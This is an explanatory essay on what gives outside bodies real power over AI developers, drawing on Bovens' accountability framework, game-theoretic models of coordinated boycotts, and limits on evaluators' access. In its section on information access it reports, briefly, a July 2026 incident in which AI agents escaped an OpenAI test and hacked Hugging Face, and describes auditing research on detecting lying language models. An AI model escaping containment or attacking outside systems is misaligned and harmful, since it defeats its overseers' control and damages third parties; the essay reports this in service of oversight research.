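# What Gives an Outside Body Real Power over AI Developers

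## Actors, forums and what accountability requires

In an accountability relationship, one party must explain its conduct to another, which can question and judge that conduct, and the first party may face consequences. Political scientists developed the idea mainly for governments, where a minister answers to parliament and an agency to an audit office. Researchers now apply it to the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) and to the bodies that try to hold them to account. These bodies include regulators and courts, as well as groups with no official role, such as a company's own workforce or a campaign by its customers. Any of them can judge an AI developer, but far fewer can give their judgment practical effect when the developer disagrees. Whether a body can do so depends partly on its legal powers, but also on what it can find out and whether others will act on its conclusions.

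Writers on AI commonly borrow their definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. The article was about the European Union, whose critics complained of "accountability deficits" but had no clear way to tell whether one existed. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation that must answer for its conduct. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or even a journalist.

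First, the actor must explain itself to a particular forum, whether it wants to or not. It has to report what it did and what resulted and, after a failure, it usually has to justify its conduct too. This explanation is owed to a specific body, so a company that tells the public whatever it chooses is only doing publicity. Open records are not enough for accountability either, because they do not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise them. Next, the forum can question whether the information is adequate or the conduct was legitimate. Finally, it passes judgement, which may mean approving a set of accounts or condemning a policy.

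The last element is consequences, which Bovens defines broadly. They include fines, criminal penalties, vetoes that let the forum block or amend the actor's decisions, and loss of reputation. When Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, went before the courts over allegations of nepotism and corruption, the bad publicity wrecked her public image and career.

The forum need not impose consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste but usually cannot stop it. Parliament reads the audit and presses the minister, who presses the agency. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. In vertical accountability, the forum has formal power over the actor, as a court does. In horizontal accountability, the actor reports to interest groups or the public mostly because it feels it should. A campaign group is a horizontal forum for an AI developer, at least until someone with more power takes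 up its concerns.

### A virtue or a mechanism

People also use "accountable" as praise for an organisation, naming a virtue: being open, fair and responsive. Melvin Dubnick, cited in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010), found "accountability" in the titles of 50 to 70 bills proposed to the US Congress in each two-year term between 2001 and 2006, though most of those bills hardly used the word again. One World Trust, a charity, ranked 30 large global organisations a year on this virtue, with scores for matters such as how they answer requests for information and handle complaints.

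Accountability as a mechanism is an arrangement between two parties, and it can exist even when the actor has no virtue. Bovens illustrates the difference between virtue and mechanism with a quarrel between two political scientists, Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer, around 1940. Friedrich relied on civil servants' own sense of responsibility, sustained by loyalty to professional standards. Finer wanted an arrangement to correct and punish officials, up to dismissing them. Bovens concludes that both had a point, since a forum needs some idea of good conduct to judge by.

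The distinction between accountability as a virtue and as a mechanism matters in practice when assessing an AI developer. A developer that publishes its safety tests and welcomes critics may well be acting virtuously, but it can also stop next year. If nobody is in a position to object, its openness was voluntary and there was no accountability mechanism.

Even a full accountability mechanism can be a weak check. Bovens reports a study by Thomas Schillemans of boards that oversee independent public agencies. The agencies' directors felt they had to keep the boards informed and could not ignore their judgment, because the boards had links to the minister. This was accountability in the full sense, and the boards gave useful advice. But they did poorly as a check on the agencies, and often "went native", coming to see matters as the agency did.

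### A permit to drill for gas

In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum, which held a lease on federal land in northeastern Wyoming, set out to build dozens of coalbed methane wells across 1,840 acres. To drill, it needed a permit from the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency in charge of the land, and under the National Environmental Policy Act the permit required an assessment of the wells' environmental effects. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study by the research institute Data & Society of how impact assessments work in fields from city budgets to privacy, describes the case.

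Anadarko, the actor, hired Big Horn Environmental Consultants to carry out the assessment. The consultants sent fieldworkers to record the state of the air, soil and water, the vulnerable species living there, and any historic or prehistoric remains. They studied Anadarko's engineering plans, graded the likely impacts by severity and recommended ways to reduce them. They also compared the plan with a smaller version of the project and with building nothing. Data & Society calls the resulting document an environmental impact statement. The Bureau's own file is titled "Environmental Assessment", which in US practice is a shorter document that an agency uses to decide whether a project needs a full statement, but the actor and the forum have the same roles in both.

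The applicant chose its own assessor, which is an obvious weakness. But the Bureau, as the forum, decided whether to grant the permit. It published the document, opened a period for public comment and weighed the damage against the government's wish for jobs and domestic energy before issuing the permit.

BLM could have acted differently. According to its *Applications for Permits to Drill*, it can approve an application, approve it with modifications, deny it or put off the decision. Its power is also limited, because it cannot approve any application until the operator meets the requirements of the environmental and historic preservation laws.

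An applicant that is refused loses the work that went into the assessment and the application, as Data & Society points out. It also loses the filing fee, which BLM's *Fixed Filing Fees* lists as $12,850 per application in fiscal year 2026. Applicants pay this fee up front whether or not the Bureau approves the application, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal. These are small sums for an oil company. The larger loss is the project itself, because the company cannot drill its lease without a permit.

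BLM's *FY 2026 Application for Permit to Drill Status Report* (2026) shows that the Bureau processed 5,132 applications from October 2025 to June 2026 and approved 4,461 of them, about 87 percent. The other 671 include denied, returned, withdrawn and cancelled applications, with no breakdown between them, so the outright denial rate is below 13 percent, perhaps well below. This could mean that companies design their projects to meet the Bureau's expectations; Bovens observes that many actors adjust their policies in anticipation of a bad verdict. It could equally mean that the Bureau approves nearly everything, and we can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

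A permit is a borderline case under the 2007 definition, because Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact, and Anadarko was accounting for wells it had not yet dug. Still, the company had to justify its plan to a body that could question and block it, and those are the parts of the relation that matter for AI.

An AI developer that wants to release a new model is in a position like Anadarko's. It has a project and assessors, either on its own staff or from outside firms, but there is no counterpart to the Bureau. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents and penalises those that fail to, but this falls well short of requiring them to ask permission. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a critique of how AI companies practise safety, also notes that the state creates no new liability for harm that AI causes. Testing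 comes mainly just before public release, which the evaluation organisation METR considers too late, because risks arise earlier, while the developer is building the model and using it internally.

The developer commissions the assessment, reads it and decides what to do about it. Data & Society found the same arrangement in human rights impact assessments, where a company examines its own effects on people and then chooses which of them to address. It found that many proposals for assessing algorithms assume this arrangement too. It concludes that voluntary audits have real effects but are not accountability, because the actor and the forum are the same party. This is one of three ways it expects forums to fail. The others are a forum too weak to compel change and a forum that lets the developer define what compliance means.

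Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, compares AI with industries that cannot refuse scrutiny. Carmakers accept inspections because the law requires them. Makers of networking equipment submit to compatibility tests because nobody would buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices. Kun thinks neither the law nor the market puts enough pressure on AI developers to make them reliably accept scrutiny of their products. *The Conscience Fallacy* proposes to create that pressure by giving developers a choice. A developer could register its training methods with a public authority, which would assess them against a recognised standard. A developer that kept its methods private would be legally liable for every reported harm unless it could prove that its model was not the cause.

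It is also an open question who should fill the Bureau's role. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that people harmed by a system through somebody's fault deserve a place in the forum, in person or through representatives such as lawyers and advocacy groups. They would also admit journalists, professional societies and government agencies. Most of these participants could question a developer but would have no power to refuse it anything, and the public at large usually remains a third party to the exchange.

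### Whether having to answer is enough

Scholars disagree about whether a body that can only ask questions and pass judgment counts as a forum. Some think it does, because reporting, justifying and debating already make an accountability relation. Bovens, following the political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strom, argues that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from providing information without consequences. The forum must be able to use the sanction, but it does not have to do so.

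Bovens used "consequences" rather than "sanctions" in the definition because "sanctions" sounds legalistic and would exclude ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies. In many countries ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone, yet they can be very effective at getting people redress. "Consequences" also covers rewards.

Kun takes the harder line that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun's model is Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that bound the king of England. Twenty-five elected barons formed the forum. Any four of them who learned of an offence could bring it to the king and demand redress. The armed force of all the barons backed this demand, and without it the king could have listened and then done nothing.

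Kun attributes to the political scientist Staffan Lindberg the narrower view that accountability includes only one sanction, for failing to answer. Suppose a developer answers every question fully and truthfully, is told that its conduct was reckless, and changes nothing. On Lindberg's view it has met its obligation, but Bovens and Kun would call the relation accountable only if the finding of recklessness could have had adverse consequences for the developer.

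In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge describes a form of accountability that does not rely on monitoring or sanctions. Voters pick a representative who already shares their aims, and the representative then explains decisions and discusses them with the voters. This is plausible for elections but transfers badly to AI, because the public did not select the developers and has no particular reason to assume that they share its aims. Mansbridge also presents this mutual communication as an ideal supplement to control by threat rather than a replacement for it.

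Recent work on AI has not settled whether accountability requires consequences. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a study of the reasons AI models give for their outputs, restates the 2007 definition but leaves out the clause on consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, requires all five of these elements for an accountability relation: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for explaining, and implications for the actor.

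For AI developers, the case for making consequences part of accountability is stronger than the case against, because developers can endure a lot of criticism without changing what they do. But the ombudsman and the audit office are good reasons not to require that the forum itself impose the consequences. A body with no penalties of its own may still have power if its verdict leads many other parties to punish the developer together.

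### Five conditions

Bovens writes that legal scholars who study a forum ask whether it is independent enough of the actor and has serious powers to investigate and to sanction. A working test for bodies that face AI developers can start from those questions, and it has five conditions.

1. Independence from the developer means that the developer does not appoint, pay or otherwise control the people who judge it.
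2. Access to information means that the body can get the facts it needs to judge the developer's conduct, including facts that the developer would prefer to keep private.
3. A recognised right to judge means that others accept, by law or by settled custom, that judging the developer is this body's business.
4. Consequences the developer cannot veto are costs that may follow an adverse judgment and that the developer has no power to cancel.
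5. The ability to bring others to act means that courts, governments, employees, customers or investors change what they do because of the body's judgment.

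## How a forum lets many parties act together

Suppose a campaign group finds that an AI developer released a model without the safety tests it had promised. The group cannot fine the developer, but customers can stop buying, employees can resign and investors can withhold money. Anyone who acts alone loses something and probably changes nothing, so each may wait for the others. The group's verdict can help solve this coordination problem by giving everyone the same reason to act at the same time.

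According to *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014), scholars usually think people obey the law either because an authority can punish them if they don't or because they have a taste for fairness. Hadfield and Weingast had already offered a third explanation in *What is Law?* (2011), a mathematical model in which ordinary people do all the punishing and an outside body only tells them when. They had in mind places such as medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe, which apparently kept legal order without a central force to back it.

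### Two buyers and one seller

In the model, two buyers, A and B, buy from the same seller in every period, with no end date. Each pays a price P in advance, and delivering the goods properly costs the seller c. Occasionally the seller gets a chance to cheat one of the buyers, saving c and still keeping the payment. No court can make it pay compensation. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for a period. The buyers cannot meet to agree on a boycott, and neither cares what happens to the other.

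What counts as a wrong is also unclear. Most buyers may accept delivery within ten days, but a manufacturer that keeps almost no stock could regard the same delivery as a serious breach. Each buyer judges by its own standard, which outsiders cannot work out with reasonable effort. So the model adds a third party whose only role is to classify deliveries as wrongful or not. Hadfield and Weingast's examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the US Supreme Court. In accountability terms, the seller is the actor and this third party is the forum.

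The seller compares what it saves by cheating with what it loses afterwards. An honest sale earns it P − c. A sale in the next period is worth less to it than a sale now, by a discount factor δ (a δ of 0.9 means that 10 next period is worth 9 today). If only one buyer boycotts, cheating costs the seller one future sale, worth δ(P − c) today. The seller will cheat anyway if c is larger than that, which rearranges to c > δP/(1+δ). If both buyers boycott, the seller loses two sales, and cheating stops paying when c < 2δP/(1+2δ). One boycotter therefore fails and two succeed when

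δP/(1+δ) < c < 2δP/(1+2δ).

With a price of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the range runs from about 4.74 to 6.43. A seller that saves 5.5 by cheating earns 4.5 on an honest sale. A lone boycott would cost it 4.05, less than the 5.5 it saves, so it cheats. A joint boycott would cost it 8.1, so it delivers properly.

If cheating saved the seller only 4, a single buyer could deter it alone. If it saved 7, even both buyers together could not deter it with a one-period boycott. A forum that only coordinates helps between these limits, where the parties have enough power together but too little separately.

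### Why punish a wrong done to someone else

A boycott also costs the buyers money. If the seller cheats A, B has to give up a profitable purchase even though the cheating didn't harm B. B might prefer to leave the punishing to A and still benefit from the seller's better behaviour. Economists call this free-riding, and it is the standard objection to any scheme in which volunteers enforce the rules.

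Hadfield and Weingast answer that B joins to protect its own future deliveries. Let V be what the goods are worth to B, and θ the chance in any period that the seller can cheat B. With nothing to deter the seller, B expects to gain (1−θ)V − P per period. With the seller deterred, B gains V − P. Joining the boycott costs B one period of the smaller amount and brings it the larger amount in every period after that. If the forum agrees with B about what is wrongful, B gains by joining when

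θ > (1−δ)(V−P)/V.

Suppose the goods are worth 15 to B. The condition then holds if the seller could cheat B more than once in thirty periods. If the risk is one in ten, B gives up 3.5 by sitting out a period and gains 1.5 in each later period, and that stream of gains is worth 13.5 today. (Above a risk of one in three, B would not buy from an undeterred seller at all, and the model leaves that case aside.)

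No real forum will agree with B about everything. If it condemns only a share r of the deliveries that B considers wrongful, B's gain falls to 13.5 × r. With these numbers, B should still join as long as r is above 0.26, which means even if the forum fails to condemn almost three quarters of those deliveries.

Going first is harder. A has to boycott alone for one period and then alongside B, so it loses 6.65 in today's terms, and it cannot be sure that B will follow. On the same numbers, A should start only if the chance that B joins, multiplied by r, is above about 0.55. Even if the forum shares A's standards perfectly, A will not start unless it thinks B is more likely than not to join. If the forum catches 70 percent of the wrongs that A cares about, A has to be 78 percent confident that B will join.

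Even after both buyers have boycotted together once, they need a reason to do it again after the next breach, since a boycott cannot undo the harm. Their reason is to deter future cheating. If B keeps buying after the forum has condemned a delivery, A and the seller will infer that the forum's standards no longer suit B. They will then expect no more joint boycotts, and the seller will be free to cheat both buyers.

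This argument deals with free-riding only because the boycott needs both buyers. If there were ten buyers and any two could hurt the seller enough, each could reasonably leave the boycott to others. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, a draft paper on federal states, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) show how quickly free-riding becomes a problem as groups grow. They use an existing model in which each member can contribute 1 to a common effort or shirk. Each contribution produces a benefit β, slightly larger than 1, which the whole group shares equally. If anyone shirks, everyone stops contributing for good. When βδ is below 1, the largest group that can hold together has β(1−δ)/(1−βδ) members. When βδ is 1 or more, a group of any size can hold together.

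With β at 1.1 and δ at 0.9, the limit is eleven members. If members care slightly less about the future (δ = 0.85), the limit falls to two. Poor information makes cooperation even harder, because members can't punish shirkers without knowing who they are. A central authority can fix this by policing the members, but it may then use its power against them. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, describes a similar problem: elites rely on the state to discipline defectors among them, but must also deter it from abusing its power.

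### What makes a verdict usable

Many bodies pass judgment on companies, but most of their judgments have no effect. Hadfield and Weingast use their model to identify the features a body needs to coordinate a boycott. These features closely resemble the traditional virtues of law, but they derive them from what the boycotters need, without assuming that anyone cares about justice.

The classifications have to be general, because B has no reason to help enforce rules that protect only A. Abstract classifications also help, since the forum knows little about B's business and a list of specific past cases may miss what B will need. But the classifications only have to be general enough to cover the people whose help the boycott requires. Hadfield and Weingast imagine adding a third buyer, a peasant, to two members of an elite who can deter the seller by themselves. The system would work just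 as well if its rules ignored wrongs against the peasant.

The forum's rules also have to be stable. The seller only needs them to stay the same between its decision and the forum's verdict, but the buyers are giving up profit now in return for protection over many years. A forum whose standards may change next year has little to offer them.

The process should be open, because the forum cannot know each buyer's circumstances in advance. The manufacturer with no stock must be able to explain why ten days is late in its case. The reasoning should also be impersonal, meaning that the same facts lead to the same verdict whoever applies the rules. A cannot offer its own opinion as the standard, since B cannot predict that opinion and has good reason to suspect it. Independence, the first of the five conditions, is therefore practical as well as fair, because people can plan around the verdicts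 of a neutral body.

Finally, the parties need a single interpretation of the rules. If A and B can read the same rules differently, A can't tell whether B's failure to boycott is desertion or honest disagreement. Hadfield and Weingast think this helps explain why developed legal systems usually have a single supreme court. AI has no equivalent. A developer's partners may hear from a regulator, an evaluation firm and several campaign groups, each with its own standard, so a partner who wants to do nothing can usually find a verdict to support that.

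The model proves only that a forum with clear and stable verdicts can hold a boycott together, not that such forums usually do. Hadfield and Weingast say that the links to openness and impersonality are partly conjecture. They leave out how the parties settle on one forum when several are available, and the possibility that a buyer threatens an unjustified complaint to extract money from the seller.

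### Why the verdict must be public

Suppose the forum wrote privately to A and to B that a delivery was wrongful. Each would know the verdict, but neither would know whether the other had received a letter, so each would still hesitate. A public announcement makes the verdict common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Publicity can therefore change people's behaviour even when it only confirms what they already privately suspected.

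Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply this to officials who receive orders to violate people's rights. Whether an official obeys such an order may depend on whether they expect their colleagues to obey it. Human rights laws can coordinate these expectations if they make clear which actions are legitimate and if their gist is common knowledge. Spending money to publicise the laws can therefore improve a government's behaviour, even if the laws stay the same.

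*Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) explains how the economist Kaushik Basu has taken the argument further. Drivers obey the speed limit because they fear the police, and the police enforce it because they fear punishment if they don't. On this view, law is only a focal point, a solution that people pick from many because they expect everyone else to pick it. If that is right, a regulator with the power to fine and a campaign group without it are less different than they look, because the regulator's fine also depends on many people doing what others expect of them, although that expectation is far more secure for the regulator.

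### The ruler's court

Members of a group can also coordinate by finding out how an actor has treated each of them. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) studies a ruler who needs captains to fight off rivals and promises to pay them after the victory. Once the battle is over, the ruler needs them less and is tempted not to pay, and no outside authority can enforce the promise.

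In the loosest of several arrangements Myerson compares, every captain deals with the ruler separately. A captain who goes unpaid will withdraw support, but the others never hear about it and keep fighting. The ruler can therefore cheat some of them, and captains who foresee this are reluctant to sign up. The alternative is a court in the old sense, where the ruler's main supporters gather regularly and all learn of a breach against any one of them. They can even infer from an unexplained absence that something has gone wrong. Captains whom the ruler has paid have no motive to raise a false alarm, because the complaint would end the arrangement and their income.

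With a weak court, a breach means that nobody will fight for the ruler when the next challenger arrives, while with a strong court, the loss of confidence triggers an immediate challenge and the ruler falls.

Myerson works through an example in which the ruler collects revenue of 90 per unit of time, a challenger appears every five units on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. A ruler who deals with captains only one by one cannot raise any force against rivals with more than about 12 captains. For a ruler with a weak court, the limit is about 16. When all the contenders have strong courts, each raises 30 captains, and the ruler pays each captain 2.5 per unit of time, for a total of 75 out of the revenue of 90.

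The example also shows why a weak court doesn't help against a rival that strong. A ruler who cheats everyone can keep the whole revenue until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360, while keeping promises is worth at most 108.6. A strong court makes cheating worth nothing, so 108.6 is enough to make keeping promises the better choice.

So it matters how soon the actor will feel the loss of support. A forum that can only spoil a company's next round of fundraising resembles the weak court. If the company has just raised enough money for three years, it can gain a lot by ignoring the verdict until then.

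Myerson's ruler benefits from having a court that can cause his downfall, since without one he could not recruit an army. A powerful party may accept a forum, or even set one up, because it needs other people to believe its promises. This is encouraging for voluntary accountability, but the court enforces what the ruler owes to his active supporters, and Myerson explicitly says that the agreement does not extend to the general population.

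In the same example, a captain should fight for the ruler only if he expects a force of more than about six to turn out. Supporting the ruler and abandoning him can therefore both be sensible, depending on what each captain thinks the others will do. The ruler's position depends on those expectations, and the court is where they can change.

### Divide and rule

The actor can escape this by treating some of its partners well. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analyses the problem as a game between a ruler and groups of citizens. The citizens can stop the ruler from violating their rights if they resist together. But the ruler needs the support of only part of the population to survive, so it can abuse one group and leave the other alone, or share the proceeds with it. The favoured group then has little reason to take risks for the victims.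 The groups may also disagree about which rights are worth defending, and Weingast argues that they will struggle to resolve such differences without some central device, such as a pact or a constitution.

The boycott example shows how little this can require. B joined the boycott to raise its gain from 3.5 to 5 per period. Suppose instead that the seller cheats A at every opportunity but always delivers properly to B. B then gets 5 without sitting out any periods, so it has nothing to gain from a boycott. A keeps buying because it knows that a lone boycott will fail. The seller keeps 5.5 each time it cheats A, and could give part of that to B if B began to consider a boycott.

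But B now depends on the seller's goodwill, because once A and B can no longer threaten a joint boycott, the seller can turn on B whenever it likes. Weingast applies the game to England's Glorious Revolution, among other cases. In the early 1680s the crown moved against the Whigs, one of the country's two political groupings, with the support of the other, the Tories. James II then alienated the Tories as well. Leading figures on both sides backed his replacement in 1688, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 set out in writing what a monarch must not do. The written list let people who agreed on little else recognise a breach, including a breach against someone else.

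A forum should apply the same standard to everyone and say in advance which acts count as a breach. An actor can still offer favours, but a party that accepts them will find it harder to claim that it saw nothing wrong.

### Whom an AI developer needs

Hadfield, Weingast and Myerson wrote about merchants, citizens and captains. Applying their models to AI developers is an extrapolation that none of them made or tested, and it fits some of a developer's partners better than others.

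| Partner | What the developer needs from it | Why it might stay after an adverse verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The skill to build and run models | Pay, and shares that lose value if the company suffers |
| Customers | Revenue | The cost of switching, and doubt that a rival is any better |
| Investors | Money for computing and salaries | Punishing the company reduces the value of their own stake |
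| Chip and cloud suppliers | Computing power | Large contracts, and sometimes a stake in the developer |
| States | Permission to operate, electricity, public contracts | Hopes of economic or military advantage over other states |

In the model, both buyers see every delivery, but AI developers often make their most important decisions where only their staff can see them. Everyone else has to rely on what a forum can find out.

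The buyers also lose little by leaving, since they miss one period and then come back. But an employee who resigns in protest may not get the job back, and a business that has built its products around one model may need months to move. De Figueiredo and Weingast find that a central government takes more from its member states when they would lose more by leaving, and an AI developer could plausibly exploit its customers' dependence in the same way. Leaving for a competitor also does little good if the competitor behaves just as badly. If a forum judges all developers by the same standard, a departing customer can at least see which competitors behave better.

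The number of partners who have to act depends on how much the developer stands to gain and how much each departure would cost it. The seller in the example saved 5.5, and each boycotter cost it 4.05, so two were enough. If skipping a set of tests lets a developer launch months early and earn a billion dollars, partners whose departure would cost it half a billion altogether will not deter it. Consumer boycotts of AI companies face a serious difficulty because a single subscriber is worth very little to the developer and knows it. Employees are far fewer and can talk to one another, and in November 2023 OpenAI's staff showed how much a joint threat to resign can do. A developer may depend on a handful of suppliers for advanced chips or cloud computing, and any one of them could cause it serious trouble alone. The forum then has little coordinating to do, but it has to persuade a company that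 profits from the developer's growth to give up some of that profit.

The assumption that nobody can be bought off looks the weakest. A developer can offer retention bonuses to key researchers, early access to important customers and a new data centre to a hesitant government. Some of its partners already have a financial interest in its success. Microsoft, for example, holds a stake in OpenAI and sells it computing power. States compete with each other, so a developer that faces strict treatment in one country can offer to invest in another.

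Staff are probably most like the buyers in the model, since they can observe the company's conduct and are few enough to organise, although their shares tie them to the company. Customers are freer to leave, but they see less and are harder to bring together. A forum without force would therefore do well to address its verdicts to a few important partners and say specifically what it wants from them. The verdict "The company released this model without the tests it had promised" is much more useful to a large customer than a verdict that the company is irresponsible, because the customer can respond by, for instance, suspending its contract until the tests are complete.

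The forum can also make going first less risky. In the model, A's main worry is that B won't follow. A forum could collect conditional pledges, which take effect only when enough partners have signed, so nobody has to boycott alone. The pledges would need to be public, or at least visible to the other signatories, for the same reason the verdict does.

None of this does much for people whose cooperation the developer doesn't need. Someone whom an AI system wrongly refuses a loan, or falsely describes as a criminal, may be neither a customer nor an employee of the company that built it. Such people are like the peasant in Hadfield and Weingast's example, because the partners can ignore them and still run an effective system of punishment. Cooper and colleagues would give them a place in the forum, where they could at least put their case. Whether anyone then acts on it depends on the partners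 believing that the same thing could happen to them, or on a legislature giving the forum its own powers.

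## Who controls the information a forum needs

A forum can bring a developer's partners together only if it has found something out. Most of the evidence about an AI model is on the developer's computers, and the developer usually decides who may look at it, for how long, and what they may publish. By restricting this access, a developer can take away much of a forum's power before the forum has judged anything.

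In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The only outside team to investigate had three members, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Its report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

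### Choosing what to examine

OpenAI limited the team to examining the period from June 26 to July 13. This excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed on seven questions in advance and that the team could not query the main model involved. So the team could describe what the agents did in July, but could not judge whether the earlier incidents should have warned the company.

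OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way for experts the company invites to confirm its safety claims or add evidence to them. On those terms, the company chooses both the assessor and the claims the assessor starts from.

An evaluator who wants to ask a different question can turn down the job and study the public product instead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments already work this way. They consider such work valuable but insufficient, because public information rarely shows exactly how a company ran its tests or whether it left out bad results.

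### Access, computing power and time

How much limited access hinders an auditor depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal and colleagues measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. The researchers varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and the size of its network, as a proxy for computing power.

In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and more computing power helped a lot, while access to the model's inner workings added little. In another, the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different query. Access to the inner workings was decisive here, because the many layers of calculation behind an answer are much harder to fake than the answer itself.

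The third task was to detect lies by large language models. On most models, nearly all the benefit of access came with the first internal layer the auditor could see. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. Deeper access sometimes lowered their scores on the unfamiliar kinds.

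Given these results, a developer that won't open up its model could bargain by offering auditors more queries and computing power instead. But these don't replace inside access for detecting manipulation. An auditor needs that access most when it suspects the developer of cheating, and a developer that is cheating has the most reason to refuse. The manipulation test used 1,500 small classifiers that the researchers built, so nobody knows how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

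According to The Decoder, METR's list of what an incident investigation requires includes running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. An outsider can do none of this without the developer's cooperation.

Computing power is expensive, and the developer often supplies it. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, but it accepted free model credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. OpenAI also let the team send queries at an unusually high rate. A university group without such help would have to raise the money, and it still couldn't do the work if OpenAI closed its account.

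OpenAI also controlled how much time the team had. The original plan was for two days on the premises. After the team's first report, OpenAI invited it back for two more days to clear up how the company had put the datasets together. When the team noted in a second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited it back again and gave it a fuller set of transcripts. METR thinks this greatly strengthened the findings, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But if the company had refused further access at either point, the team would have had to publish using records it already considered inadequate.

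### Publishing and being asked back

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. For the July incident, OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public.

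METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The public version opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This safeguard is useful because readers can learn that something is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for how much it matters.

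In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. A month after Amodei's statement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

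The negotiations concerned "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, full editorial control and direct contact with the board. The company could redact material only for a limited time and for listed reasons such as security and privacy. It could not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding could not depend on favourable ones. The signatories want these conditions codified and enforced, but for now a developer can sign a weaker agreement.

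OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them credible partners and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions the evaluators' independence, arguing that many groups in the AI Evaluator Forum share funders and that staff move between these groups and the AI companies.

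A developer can have some influence over an outside evaluator's report without censoring it, because it can decline to invite the evaluator back. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies. While drafting the July report, its staff knew that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected some of their decisions on wording and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and there is no sign that it suppressed a finding.

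Governments face the same problem when they rely on developers' consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The equivalent US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press. An institute that tested a developer's last model has no right to test the next one, and its results soon lose their value as the developer changes its systems.

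### Taking part without authority

Much AI evaluation outside the richest countries depends on free credits and on invitations from better-equipped partners. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority in such arrangements. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. A team may have one without the other, or only limited design authority, as when it writes questions for a test whose scoring rules someone else has set.

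The researchers searched public documents from November 2022 to December 2025 and chose twelve African evaluation projects from more than 200 candidate sources. Three of the researchers independently coded every project, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Who held authority | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design | 4 | None in one, minimal in one, not assessed in two |
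| African teams led the design, but outsiders controlled the resources or the team used none | 5 | Partial in three, limited to critique or analysis in two |
| African teams led the design and controlled some or all of the resources | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, is typical of the middle group. Masakhane, an African research community, designed it and used it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several of the co-authors worked there. The team published independently, but it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended its access at any time. Adan and colleagues also looked at the access programmes that such projects rely on. None offers long-term access that renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what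 researchers may publish.

More equipment would not solve every case. In a study of fetal ultrasound, hospitals in five African countries collected the scans, while researchers in Spain did all the analysis on a single ordinary graphics card. The African hospitals lacked authority over the evaluation and the expertise to run it, which a faster computer would not have provided.

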